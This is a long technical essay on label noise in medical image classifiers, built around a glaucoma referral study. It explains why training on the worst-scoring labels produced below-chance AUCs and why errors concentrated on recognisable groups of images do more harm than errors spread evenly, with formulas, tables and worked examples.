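With the 10,000 worst labels, the network ranked a referable photograph below a non-referable one in 81% of pairs. Uninformative labels would have left the AUC near 0.5, so the network had learned something real about glaucoma, but with the two classes reversed. Adding more of these labels strengthened the reversal at first, and the AUC fell from 0.301 with 1,000 labels to 0.188 with 10,000.

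At 35,000 photographs each, the two sets are the better-labeled and worse-labeled halves of the same data, with equal shares of "refer" labels. The AUC is 0.951 after training on the better half and 0.600 after training on the worse half. Above that size the sets overlap, and the gap soon closes.

Only some of the worst 25,000 labels are wrong. The error rates of the half-data networks on the tune set allow a rough estimate of what these 25,000 labels are. About 6,000 are "refer" labels, and probably all of them conflicted with the network's prediction. About 19,000 are "do not refer" labels, but only 5,000 or 6,000 labels of that kind conflicted with a prediction in the whole training set, so the other 13,000 or so must be labels that the prediction supported with low confidence. Fewer than half of the 25,000 labels therefore conflicted with a prediction, and some of those were correct,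 but training on the 25,000 still produced an AUC of 0.212.

More surprisingly, discarding bad labels did not raise the AUC at any set size. It was 0.954 with all 70,000 labels, 0.953 with the best 60,000 and 0.950 with the best 30,000. The bad labels did no measurable harm when mixed with the good ones, even though the full set included all the labels that produced a reversed ranking when a network was trained on them alone.

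These differences are too small to mean much. The highest AUC in the table, 0.957, came from training on the worst 60,000 labels, the set left after removing the 10,000 best. The tune set has 378 referable photographs, so the choice of photographs alone gives an AUC near 0.95 a margin of error of about 0.015. The margin is narrower when two networks are compared on the same photographs, but a gain or loss of half a percentage point could easily have gone unnoticed.

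Correcting labels could similarly have raised Zhang and colleagues' accuracy only slightly. After they corrected the labels that their method had flagged, the best accuracy on 1,400 test photographs rose from 95.93% to 96.50%, a difference of eight photographs. With every label correct, it was 96.57%.

Training on the best 30,000 labels saved no labelling, because Hsu and colleagues needed all 70,000 mixed labels to find them. They also report no tune-set AUC for 30,000 labels chosen at random, so the table does not show how much choosing good labels contributed to the 0.950.

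### Four signs of glaucoma

Graders had also recorded individual signs in each photograph, and Hsu and colleagues repeated the procedure for four of these signs. For each sign, they used separate quality scores and trained separate networks on the best and worst 25,000 labels. The AUCs are again for the tune set.

| Sign | AUC, best 25,000 labels | AUC, worst 25,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Notch in the rim | 0.882 | 0.141 |
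| Bleeding near the disc | 0.729 | 0.382 |
| Damage to the nerve fibre layer | 0.717 | 0.370 |
| Large cup-to-disc ratio | 0.926 | 0.882 |

The ranking reversed for three of the signs, most strongly for notches. For the cup-to-disc ratio, which compares the height of the cup with that of the whole disc, the worst labels did almost as well as the best. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the ratio being the most objective of the four measurements, whereas graders can easily overlook a notch or a small haemorrhage.

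The ratio's scale, in steps of 0.1, may be another reason. Phene and colleagues counted a ratio of 0.7 or more as large, so recording 0.6 instead of 0.7 changes the yes-or-no answer. But a network trained on the ratio itself gets a label that is only slightly wrong, whereas a missed notch is simply labeled "no". If most of the bad ratio labels were near misses, a network could still learn from them that larger cups have higher ratios. The study does not report how far off they were.

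Hsu and colleagues add a column of AUCs for "all data": 0.908 for notches, 0.758 for bleeding, 0.778 for nerve fibre damage and 0.922 for the ratio. These are identical to the figures that Phene and colleagues had published for the main test set, using the averaged output of ten networks and a larger training set. The photographs, the networks and the amount of data therefore all differ from those in the other two columns. Although the figures seem to favour using all the labels for three of the signs, the comparison does not show how much the worst labels lower the AUC.

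### Starting with 40,000 labels

Hsu and colleagues expected bad labels to matter more when a project has fewer labels. To test this, they drew 40,000 of the training photographs at random and treated the other 30,000 as unlabelled. They repeated the whole procedure on this smaller set, from splitting it in half to ranking the labels. They then compared the best 25,000, 30,000 and 35,000 labels on the tune set and chose 30,000.

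They tested three networks on the project's three test sets. One was trained on all 70,000 labels, one on all 40,000 labels in the smaller set, and one on the best 30,000 of those 40,000.

| Test set | Source of the reference labels | AUC, all 70,000 labels | AUC, best 30,000 of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,205 photographs | Panels of glaucoma specialists | 0.933 | 0.927 |
| 9,642 patients | Medical records | 0.855 | 0.843 |
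| 346 patients | Full glaucoma examination | 0.886 | 0.882 |

This time, discarding labels helped. The network trained on the best 30,000 labels had a higher AUC on every test set than the one trained on all 40,000. The p-values were 0.029 for the specialist panels and below 0.001 for the other two.

The AUCs of the unfiltered 40,000-label network appear only in a chart, but they can be estimated from the published significance tests. One of these checks whether the unfiltered network was worse than the filtered one by a margin of 0.02, and a p-value of 0.5 means that the observed gap equals that margin. The p-value was 0.497 for the specialist panels, so the gap was almost exactly 0.02 and the unfiltered AUC was about 0.907. The gap was slightly smaller for the medical records (p = 0.37) and clearly larger for the full examinations (p = 0.99). Removing a quarter of the labels therefore raised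 the AUC by about 0.02 or more.

For the comparison with the 70,000-label network, Hsu and colleagues used the same margin, deciding in advance to call the filtered network "non-inferior" if they could rule out a loss of 0.02 or more. They could in all three test sets (p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.007). The unfiltered network did not meet this criterion in any of them. A non-inferior network can still be slightly worse, and on the medical records the filtered network lost 0.012, more than half of the permitted amount. Hsu and colleagues put the reduction in labelling at approximately 50%, but going from 70,000 labels to 40,000 is a reduction of 43%.

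Ranking the two classes separately made less difference. This stratified method did significantly better than the original noisy cross-validation on the specialist panels' test set. On the other two test sets, both methods improved on the unfiltered network, with no significant difference between them.

Training with low-quality labels produced worse models than leaving those labels out in the 40,000-label experiment, but not with the full data. When Freeman and colleagues cite the study, they state the first result as a general finding. The size of the training set could plausibly explain the difference, but the models were also tested on different photographs. Hsu and colleagues tested the models trained on filtered versions of the full data only on the tune set, and they report the 40,000-label comparison only for the three test sets. Filtering the full data might have helped on those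 test sets too.

### One training run and one tune set

Each AUC in this experiment comes from a single training run. Two networks trained on the same data with the same settings still differ, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the photographs. The study's confidence intervals account for the choice of test photographs but not for this variation, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge.

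In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), ten retinopathy networks that differed only in the random starting values for their final stage of training varied more in AUC on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. In the glaucoma study, the patients with medical records and those with full examinations came from clinics that had supplied no training photographs, so the gain from filtering could be partly luck for those patients. Agreement across the three test sets is weaker support than it seems, because the same two networks produced all three results. But luck is not a credible explanation for the gap between 0.917 and 0.188, or for low AUCs at four set sizes in a row.

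The tune set was used both to decide when to stop training and to measure the AUCs for the best and worst labels, so those AUCs are slightly too high. This bias cannot have caused the reversed rankings, because it works in the opposite direction. It is another reason to ignore small differences near 0.95.

The experiment also does not compare spread-out errors with concentrated ones at the same noise rate. The worst labels were wrong more often than the best, but they also came from different photographs, which were selected because the label and the image seemed to conflict. Separating the effect of how many errors there are from the effect of where they fall would require a training set with trusted labels. Researchers could reverse 20% of the labels at random in one copy of the set, reverse the same number on one kind of photograph in another, and train a network on each. Hsu and colleagues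 had no trusted labels for their training photographs. The specialist regraded only 1.8% of them, all from the bottom of the ranking, so the overall noise rate is unknown.

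## Why a model trained on the worst labels scores below chance

When Hsu and colleagues trained a network on the 10,000 labels with the lowest quality scores, it ranked patients in reverse, with an AUC of 0.188 on the tune set. Both wrong labels and the way the researchers selected the labels can cause such a reversal.

### Random labels and reversed labels

If someone labels photographs by tossing a coin, a large network can memorise the labels, but nothing in a new photograph predicts a coin toss. The network's scores for new patients are therefore unrelated to their disease, and the AUC is close to 0.5.

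Suppose a grader judges every photograph correctly but records each answer as its opposite. The network still learns the signs that correct labels would have taught it, such as a large cup, but gives eyes with those signs a low score. If correct labels would have produced an AUC of 0.95, these produce 0.05. A model with an AUC of 0 still separates the two classes perfectly, as Howard (2026) notes in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. Reversing the glaucoma network's scores would raise its AUC from 0.188 to 0.812, not far below the 0.848 from training on the 1,000 best labels.

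### When wrong labels reverse the ranking

Let p be the true probability that a patient with a given photograph should be referred. Suppose that graders mislabel a share a of the patients who should be referred and a share b of those who should not. A "refer" label can then arise in two ways. Either the patient needs referral and the grader is right, which has probability (1 − a)p, or the patient does not and the grader is wrong, which has probability b(1 − p). Adding the two gives

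probability of a "refer" label = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a general version of this formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. A network that trains on many such labels learns to estimate the left-hand side, which is linear in p with slope 1 − a − b. If the slope is positive, patients with a higher p get higher scores and the ranking is correct. If the slope is zero, every patient has the same chance of a "refer" label, so the labels carry no information about p. If a + b exceeds 1, the slope is negative and the ranking reverses.

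| Labels | a | b | Slope | "Refer" labels among patients who need referral | "Refer" labels among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Typical single grader for retinopathy | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 75% | 2% |
| Coin tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| "Refer" given at random to 24% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 | 24% | 24% |
| The regraded glaucoma photographs | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.62 | 20% | 82% |
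| Two headings swapped | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0% | 100% |

The condition a + b > 1 is equivalent to "more than half of the labels are wrong" only when both classes are equally common. If 100 of 1,000 patients need referral, and graders miss 95 of them and wrongly refer 90 of the other 900, only 18.5% of the labels are wrong. But a "refer" label is then twice as common among patients who do not need referral (10% against 5%), so the ranking reverses. If graders instead miss 10 of the 100 and wrongly refer 540 of the 900, then 55% of the labels are wrong, but the ranking does not reverse.

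A network can rank patients correctly and still make wrong referral decisions. With the retinopathy grader's error rates, a patient whose true probability of needing referral is 0.60 has a 0.46 chance of a "refer" label, so a network trained on those labels with a threshold of 0.5 would not refer that patient. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) proves that when a + b is below 1, the best classifier for the noisy labels has the same receiver operating characteristic curve as the best one for correct labels, but the two classifiers need different thresholds to reach the same point on the curve.

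Theorists usually rule out the reversed case by assumption, as Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) do in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, which presents a method they apply to pneumonia X-rays. They have good reason to, because noisy labels alone do not determine the sign of the slope. Blanchard and colleagues point out that swapping the two classes and adjusting the error rates to match would explain the same recorded labels equally well. Choosing between the two explanations requires an outside reference.

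When several people label each image, the others' answers can serve as that reference. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, score each person by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals 1 − a − b. A person who scores zero is a "spammer", who labels without looking. A person who scores well below zero can tell the classes apart, so their labels are useful once flipped, which existing algorithms can do automatically. With a single grader, there are no other answers to compare against. In the glaucoma study, the outside references were the tune set and the specialist who regraded the lowest-scoring photographs.

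### Experiments that push past the limit

With two classes and evenly spread noise, a equals b, so the ranking should reverse once more than half of the labels are wrong. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) calls this threshold the tipping point. In its experiments with small networks trained on artificial data, accuracy held up well until the tipping point and then dropped steeply as the networks began to fit the wrong labels. With more classes, each wrong answer gets a smaller share of evenly spread errors, so the tipping point is higher, at 90% wrong labels for ten classes.

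Medical images showed a less clear reversal. In *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise*, Gündel and Maier (2019) trained a network to recognise tuberculosis using 560 chest X-rays. In one experiment they flipped a new random selection of labels on every pass through the data. The AUC was 0.905 with 40% of the labels flipped, 0.639 with 50% and 0.475 with 60%. Flipping 60% of the labels is equivalent to swapping the two classes and then flipping 40%, so a complete reversal would have given an AUC of about 0.095 (1 − 0.905).

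Early stopping probably explains the difference. Gündel and Maier kept the version of the network that was most accurate on correctly labelled X-rays. A network does worse on those X-rays as it learns a reversed ranking, so the version kept is an earlier one that had learned little. Choosing a version with correct labels can also help a network whose training labels are useless, which may be why the AUC at 50% was above chance. The test set had only about 160 X-rays, so an AUC of 0.475 is indistinguishable from chance (0.5).

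Hsu and colleagues also used correctly labelled photographs to decide when to stop training, yet their networks ended with AUCs far below 0.5. An untrained network has an AUC of about 0.5, so strictly keeping the best version would have produced an AUC close to that. Their first check may have come after the network had learned the reversed pattern.

### The slope for the regraded photographs

If we take the specialist's answers as correct, 466 of the 1,277 regraded photographs should have been labeled "refer". The original graders had marked 372 of these 466 "do not refer", so a = 372/466 = 0.80. They had marked 667 of the other 811 photographs "refer", so b = 667/811 = 0.82. The slope is 1 − 0.80 − 0.82 = −0.62, with a sampling error of about ±0.05.

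The same counts show the reversal without a formula. The specialist would have referred 12% of the patients the first graders referred and 72% of those they did not. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes such training data as two groups with different shares of true positives. If the group marked positive has the smaller share, the classifier's answers "must be flipped".

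Only 23.6% of the labels in the training sets were "refer", compared with 60% of the regraded labels. If each kind of label were wrong as often in the training sets as in the regrading, a would be 0.95 and b would be 0.49, giving a slope of −0.44. This difference in mix changes the size of the slope but not its sign.

The size of the slope mainly affects how much data the network needs. With unlimited photographs and constant error rates, any negative slope would completely reverse the ranking, giving an AUC of about 0.05. At a slope of −0.44, the difference in labelling between the two classes is less than half as large as with correct labels, so the network needs roughly five times as many photographs to find a pattern. This may be one reason why training on 10,000 of the worst labels reversed the ranking more strongly than training on 1,000.

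### Correct labels can also produce a reversed ranking

Hsu and colleagues treat the low AUCs as a sign that the low-scoring labels "may in fact be incorrect". This inference depends on the tune labels being mostly right, which is reasonable because each is a majority vote of three specialists. It also depends on the low AUC not being due to chance in the selection of tune photographs. For a network that ranks at random, the standard error of the AUC on the tune set is about 0.017, so 0.188 is about 18 standard errors below chance. The weak premise is that only wrong labels can train a network to rank in reverse. Hsu and colleagues chose these photographs because the labels seemed to conflict with a network's predictions, and choosing photographs this way can reverse the ranking even if the labels are correct.

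Suppose that every label is correct and that the selecting network refers every eye with a large cup and no others. Among 1,000 invented photographs, it correctly classifies 45% of the referable eyes and 90% of the others, about the same as the half-data networks in the study.

| Correct label | Large cup (network refers) | Small cup (network does not refer) |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 90 | 110 |
| Do not refer | 80 | 720 |

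The 190 labels that conflict with the network are 110 "refer" labels on small cups and 80 "do not refer" labels on large cups. A new network that trains on only these 190 photographs and uses only cup size will therefore learn to refer eyes with small cups and not those with large ones. Its AUC on all 1,000 photographs is 0.325, although nobody made a labelling mistake.

The selecting network's AUC is 0.675, and 0.325 is 1 minus that. A network trained only on labels that contradict another network's predictions learns to predict the opposite, whether the label or the other network was right about each photograph. Because the selecting network ranks patients better than chance, its opposite ranks them worse. The formula does not predict this because it assumes that nobody used the labels to decide which photographs to include. With a and b both zero, it gives a slope of 1.

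Real photographs show more than cup size. The 110 missed eyes might have notches or haemorrhages, and a new network could learn something correct from these, which would raise its AUC. The example shows only that correct labels can lead to an AUC below 0.5.

It also helps explain why training on the worst 25,000 glaucoma labels produced an AUC of 0.212, although fewer than half of those labels conflicted with a prediction. By the rough estimate given earlier, the half-data networks would have referred 5,000 to 6,000 of the photographs, all of which were labelled "do not refer". They would not have referred the other 19,000 or so, but about 30% of those were labelled "refer". The photographs that the networks would have referred were therefore less likely to be labelled "refer" than the rest.

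### What the blind regrading adds

The best defense of Hsu and colleagues is that, besides measuring the AUC, they had a specialist regrade the lowest-scoring photographs blind. If the first labels had been correct, the specialist should have confirmed most of them. Instead, the specialist reversed 81% of the referral decisions, including 88% of the "refer" labels. It was most plausible for the "refer" labels that the networks were wrong and the labels right, because the half-data networks did poorly on referable eyes.

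This evidence depends on one specialist. Mistakes by the specialist that were unrelated to the first grader's would only have moved the measured slope closer to zero, so they cannot have made it negative. Errors shared with the network matter more, because the network and the first grader disagreed on every photograph in the set. If the specialist misread a photograph in the same way as the network, a correct first label would count as wrong. About 37% of the 1,039 reversals, or some 390 photographs, would have to be mistakes of this kind to bring the slope up to zero. That many shared mistakes seems unlikely, but a second independent regrading could have tested it. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the quality score may be biased towards the views of glaucoma specialists.

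The regrading also covers few of the labels that produced the low AUCs. Even if all 1,277 photographs were among the worst 10,000, they would make up only about an eighth of that set. Many of the other labels may be wrong too, but it is unknown how much of the reversal came from wrong labels and how much from the method of selection.

The results for individual signs are inconclusive. The worst 25,000 labels for the cup-to-disc ratio still produced an AUC of 0.882, so choosing the lowest-scoring labels does not always reverse the ranking. Graders may have seldom made large errors on the ratio, or the half-data networks may have predicted it well, leaving few conflicts to select. A useful control would be to run the whole procedure on a large set with trusted labels and train a network on the "worst" of them. That network's AUC would show how far selection alone can lower the score.

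### Why the crossing point is not an error rate

Training on the worst labels gave an AUC of 0.369 with 30,000 photographs and 0.600 with 35,000. Linear interpolation puts an AUC of 0.5 at about 33,000 photographs. This may suggest, but does not establish, that half of those 33,000 labels were wrong, which would be nearly a quarter of the full training set.

That conclusion would not follow even if the formula applied. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that a + b = 1, which is compatible with many overall error rates. With 23.6% of labels reading "refer", 36% of labels would be wrong if 23.6% of the patients truly needed referral, and 50% would be wrong if half of them did.

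In any case, the formula does not apply, because the quality score determined which photographs were in the set. Larger sets of the worst labels include more healthy-looking eyes with the label "do not refer", which teach the network something correct. At some size, these outweigh the labels that teach the opposite. Nearly all of the 8,260 "refer" labels in the worst 35,000 probably still conflicted with the decisions the half-data networks predicted, yet the AUC was already above 0.5. The AUC could cross 0.5 in the same way even if every label were correct.

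### Why ordinary single-grader labels rarely reverse a ranking

In the retinopathy study by Krause and colleagues, a + b was below 0.3 for every grader. Carelessness alone cannot push the sum above 1, because a grader who guesses blindly has a sum of exactly 1, however often they guess "refer". A sum above 1 requires a systematic cause, such as a misunderstood instruction or a clinical sign that graders consistently interpret backwards.

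A reversed grader also has limited influence on a large project. If one grader swapped the two headings on 10% of the labels and the rest had a slope of 0.73, the overall slope would still be 0.56, assuming everyone graded a similar mix of patients. The glaucoma data as a whole behaved like ordinary data of this kind, since training on all 70,000 labels gave an AUC of 0.954. The reversal appeared only after Hsu and colleagues gathered the labels that conflicted most with what a model learned from the rest of the data.

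### Other causes of scores below chance

A developer who sees an AUC below 0.5 should first check whether the program has swapped the two classes. A swap in either the training labels or the test labels gives exactly 1 minus the correct AUC.

A low score can be bad luck when there are few test patients. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, a classifier had a mean accuracy of 61% on all 268 people, but its accuracy on test sets of 20 ranged from 35% to 95%. With test sets of 100, the lowest was 51%. Luck can also raise a score. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites accuracies as high as 70% on small two-class data sets with uninformative labels.

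The testing procedure can also reverse a ranking. In leave-one-out cross-validation, researchers hold out one patient for testing, train on the rest, and repeat this for every patient. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that holding out a positive patient lowers the share of positives in the training data, while holding out a negative patient raises it. With five positives and five negatives, the share is 4/9 when the held-out patient is positive and 5/9 when negative. A model that ignores the images and returns this share as its score gives every negative patient a higher score than every positive one. Its AUC is therefore 0, even though every label is correct. This could not have affected the glaucoma networks, because each one scored the whole tune set after a single round of training.

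Small samples with weak predictors can also produce below-chance results, an effect some researchers call anti-learning. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* reports forecasts that did well on the training data but worse than chance on the test data. Reversing the forecasts would have helped, but nobody could have known that before seeing the outcomes, so the study treats these results as a lack of skill. A developer who wants to reverse a model's scores needs one set of trusted labels to find out that the ranking is backwards and another to check that the reversed scores work on new patients.

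## Why the same number of errors does more harm when concentrated

The formula for a reversed ranking uses the same chance of a wrong label for every patient of the same true class. In practice, clinicians misread some kinds of image much more often than others. If enough of their errors fall on one kind, a classifier can learn the wrong answer for it, even when most labels in the data set are correct.

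### Three types of label noise

A truly positive image has a chance a of getting a wrong label, and a truly negative image has a chance b. The types of noise differ in what can affect a and b.

| Type | Definition | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | a and b are equal, and the same for every image | A software fault swaps the referral answer on a random 5% of records |
| Class-dependent | a and b differ, but each is the same for every image of its class | A form defaults to "do not refer" and fails to save a random tenth of the "refer" answers |
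| Image-dependent | a, b or both vary with what the image shows | Graders mislabel blurred X-rays more often than sharp ones |

The X-ray example comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose method for pneumonia images allows for both class-dependent and image-dependent noise. Clinicians' errors rarely fit the first two definitions exactly. The retinopathy graders' errors in Krause and colleagues' study look class-dependent, but the graders probably missed small lesions more often than large ones, which would make the noise image-dependent as well. Image-dependent noise can be mild. It becomes concentrated when most errors fall on a limited, identifiable part of the data.

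### One noise rate, three outcomes

Suppose that 15% of labels are wrong and that the two classes are separable, meaning that every image shows enough to determine the right answer. Also suppose that a quarter of the images are recognisable as a group, such as photographs of very short-sighted eyes, and that this group has the same share of positives as the rest. With unlimited data, a classifier learns the most common label among images that look alike, so it makes mistakes only where wrong labels outnumber correct ones.

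| Wrong labels in the recognisable quarter | Wrong labels elsewhere | Accuracy, unlimited data | AUC, unlimited data | Accuracy, 25 labels per set of look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 75% | 0.94 | 79% |
| 45% | 5% | 100% | 1.00 | 92% |

When errors are evenly spread, the correct label is in the majority everywhere, so the best classifier is unchanged. But when 60% of the labels are wrong in the quarter of the images where errors are concentrated, the classifier learns to give the wrong answer there. More data makes this slightly worse, because with only 25 labels the correct one is sometimes in the majority by chance.

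The problem would barely show in the AUC. If the classifier's score is the share of "refer" labels among look-alikes, positives in the affected quarter score 0.4 and negatives there score 0.6, while positives elsewhere score 1 and negatives 0. A positive ranks below a negative only when both come from the affected quarter, which is true of one positive-negative pair in 16. The AUC is therefore 0.94, although the classifier gets every patient in that quarter wrong at a threshold of 0.5.

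If 45% of labels are wrong in the quarter and 5% elsewhere, the correct label is still the majority, so the best classifier is again unchanged. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds whenever positives and negatives that look the same are equally likely to be mislabeled and that likelihood is below 50% for every image.

Their result applies only to a decision threshold of 0.5. Screening programmes often choose a lower one to miss fewer patients with the disease. At a threshold of 0.2, a classifier trained on labels that are 45% wrong in one quarter of patients would refer every healthy patient in that quarter, because they score 0.45. If the errors were evenly spread, healthy patients would score 0.15 and the classifier would refer none of them. A developer can correct for evenly spread errors by moving one threshold, but errors that depend on the image would require a different threshold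 for each kind of image.

### The cost in training images

Noise that leaves the best classifier unchanged still makes it harder to find. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why evenly spread noise preserves the order of classifiers from best to worst. Suppose a classifier is truly wrong on a share e of images, and a share r of the labels are wrong. The classifier disagrees with a recorded label either when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong:

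disagreement = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e

If r is below 50%, a classifier with a lower true error also disagrees less with the noisy labels, but the gap between classifiers narrows as r rises. Take two classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10%. At r = 15% they disagree with 18.5% and 22% of the labels, a gap of 3.5 points. At r = 45% they disagree with 45.5% and 46%, a gap of half a point, which is one-tenth of the gap in true error. Random variation in the gap falls with the square root of the number of images, so detecting the half-point gap takes about 100 times as many images as it would with correct labels. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2r)².

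| Share of labels wrong (r) | Images needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 15% | 2 times |
| 30% | 6 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 49% | 2,500 times |

The same factor appears in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016), which studies classifiers that sort cases into groups and take a majority vote in each. If all members of a group belong to one class, the paper's formula guarantees a correct vote with 95% probability from 13 labels at r = 15%, but the same guarantee requires 600 labels at r = 45%. These bounds are loose, so fewer labels would usually be enough.

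The need for extra images to make up for wrong labels applies separately to each part of the data. With errors evenly spread at 15%, a developer needs about twice as many images of every kind. With 45% wrong in one quarter and 5% elsewhere, the affected quarter needs 100 times as many images, while the rest needs only 1.2 times as many. A data set large enough for evenly spread errors could therefore be too small by a factor of about 50 in that quarter. This is why, in the table of outcomes, accuracy with 25 labels per set of look-alikes is 92% for concentrated errors and 100% for evenly spread ones.

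In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove that no training method that has only the noisy labels can avoid this harm in the worst case. They define relative signal strength as how strongly the noisy labels favour the right answer for a given image, compared with correct labels. For two classes with the same error rate r, it is 1 − 2r, or zero if r is 50% or more. Their bound on the extra error has two parts. One shrinks as the training set grows, but more slowly where the signal is weak. The other is the share of images with little or no signal, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce.

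In the 60% example, that share is a quarter, so a classifier trained as if all labels were correct has an error rate of 25%. A developer who knew which quarter was unreliable, but not that most of its labels were reversed, could reduce the error rate to 12.5% by guessing at random there.

These calculations treat each kind of image as a separate problem, but a network can apply what it learns from one kind to another. If a large cup means the same thing in short-sighted eyes as in other eyes, correct labels on the other eyes can partly make up for wrong labels on the short-sighted eyes. The harm then depends on whether the network learns a separate rule for the affected images.

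### A careless grader with a random sample of images

Suppose four graders each label a random quarter of the images. Three make no mistakes and the fourth is wrong 60% of the time. These numbers match the example in which the classifier learned a quarter of cases backwards, but here it learns none backwards, even though all the errors come from one person.

The network receives the photograph and the label, but not who assigned the label. The careless grader labelled a quarter of the photographs with a large cup, so 15% of the labels on those photographs are wrong. The same is true of photographs with a small cup, a haemorrhage or a blur. The errors are concentrated in one grader's labels but spread evenly over the images, so their main effect is that training needs about twice as many images.

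*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for a pool of workers who receive items at random. The number of labels needed depends on the pool's average error rate, even if individual workers' error rates differ widely. The paper also finds that collecting one label for each of many items takes slightly fewer labels in total than collecting several for each of fewer items and taking a majority vote. This supports single grading when errors are evenly spread, but the result does not apply to images that most graders misread.

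The outcome changes if the careless grader reads every photograph from one clinic and that clinic's camera leaves a recognisable tint. Because the errors are now tied to a visible feature, the network can learn one rule for tinted photographs and another for the rest. A faint tint may not be enough to reverse the network's answer. The noise rate for a given appearance is 60% multiplied by the probability that the careless grader labelled an image with that appearance, so it exceeds 50% only when that probability is above 83%. Below that level, the tint raises the local noise rate and the number of images needed, but does not reverse the answer.

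Concentrated errors therefore harm a classifier when it can identify from the image where labels are likely to be wrong. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) derive a similar weighting for patient groups. In their experiments, they found significant harm only when a network could readily identify the mislabelled group from the image. The mammography study *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that the size of the group has a separate effect.

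### Tipping points

Oyen and colleagues derive the error rate at which the correct label stops being the most common one, for any number of classes c. If a fraction r of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the correct label has a share of 1 − r and each of the c − 1 wrong labels has a share of r/(c − 1). These shares are equal when r = (c − 1)/c, which is 75% for the four-step glaucoma scale. In simulations, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed at 50% with two classes and at 90% with ten, matching the formula.

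These high limits apply only when the errors are divided among many wrong classes. In class-dependent noise, graders may confuse each class with only a few others. If the errors for each class are divided equally among s wrong classes, the tipping point is s/(s + 1). When every mislabelled "likely glaucoma" image is labelled "high-risk suspect", s is 1 and the tipping point is 50%, even though the scale has four grades. A yes-or-no referral decision has only one wrong answer, so its errors can't be divided among several classes.

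Two studies of text classification from November 2026 measured the cost of sending errors to plausible wrong classes:

- In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), wrong labels on 20% of the training texts lowered a model's accuracy by 3.4 points when they were spread over all the other classes. When every error in a class went to the one class most easily confused with it, the loss was 7.4 points. For a simpler model based on word counts, the losses at 40% noise were 19.5 and 35.1 points. Each result for the first model comes from a single training run.
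- *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found losses of 3.9 and 7.0 points at 30% noise, comparing errors spread over all classes with errors confined to the three classes nearest the true one.

Both studies varied which wrong label an item received, but not which items were mislabelled. In a yes-or-no task, only the choice of mislabelled items can vary, because each item has just one possible wrong label.

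When noise depends on the image, even a very low average noise rate can make a classifier learn the wrong class for some images. If 60% of the labels are wrong in 1% of the images and none are wrong elsewhere, the overall noise rate is only 0.6%, but a classifier with enough data learns the wrong class for that entire 1%. The harm is still limited, since *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that the worst-case unavoidable error grows in proportion to the noise rate. For two separable classes and unlimited data, this error is about twice the noise rate, because noise does the most harm when just over half the labels are wrong in as many images as possible. If 15% of labels are wrong, the worst case affects about 30% of images and reduces accuracy to about 70%.

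### What Oyen and colleagues found

Oyen and colleagues used artificial data to test how the location of label errors affects a classifier. They knew the exact probability of each class at every point. Each point had two features and belonged to one of up to ten classes, with 100 training points per class. They placed the errors in several ways, including mainly near the boundaries between classes and mainly far from them. For each arrangement, they trained a small network five times and tested it on correct labels.

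Errors far from the boundaries did the most harm, and clearly lowered accuracy even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. In another arrangement, every point was equally likely to be mislabelled, but its position determined which wrong label it got. Accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from accuracy under class-dependent noise, so the harm came from which points were mislabelled. With five features, the difference between image-dependent and class-dependent noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew.

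They also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 60,000 small colour photographs of everyday objects and animals in 10 and 100 classes. For the image-dependent noise, they mainly mislabelled photographs that looked typical of their class by an automatic measure of visual similarity. The table shows accuracy measured against correct labels after ordinary training, with no correction for the noise.

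| Data set and noise rate | One wrong class: class-dependent | One wrong class: image-dependent | Five wrong classes: class-dependent | Five wrong classes: image-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 66.9% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 35.3% | 35.9% | 48.7% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 57.4% | 53.8% | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 42.2% | 37.2% | 47.8% | 39.3% |
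| CIFAR-100, 60% | 24.3% | 20.4% | 34.2% | 22.7% |

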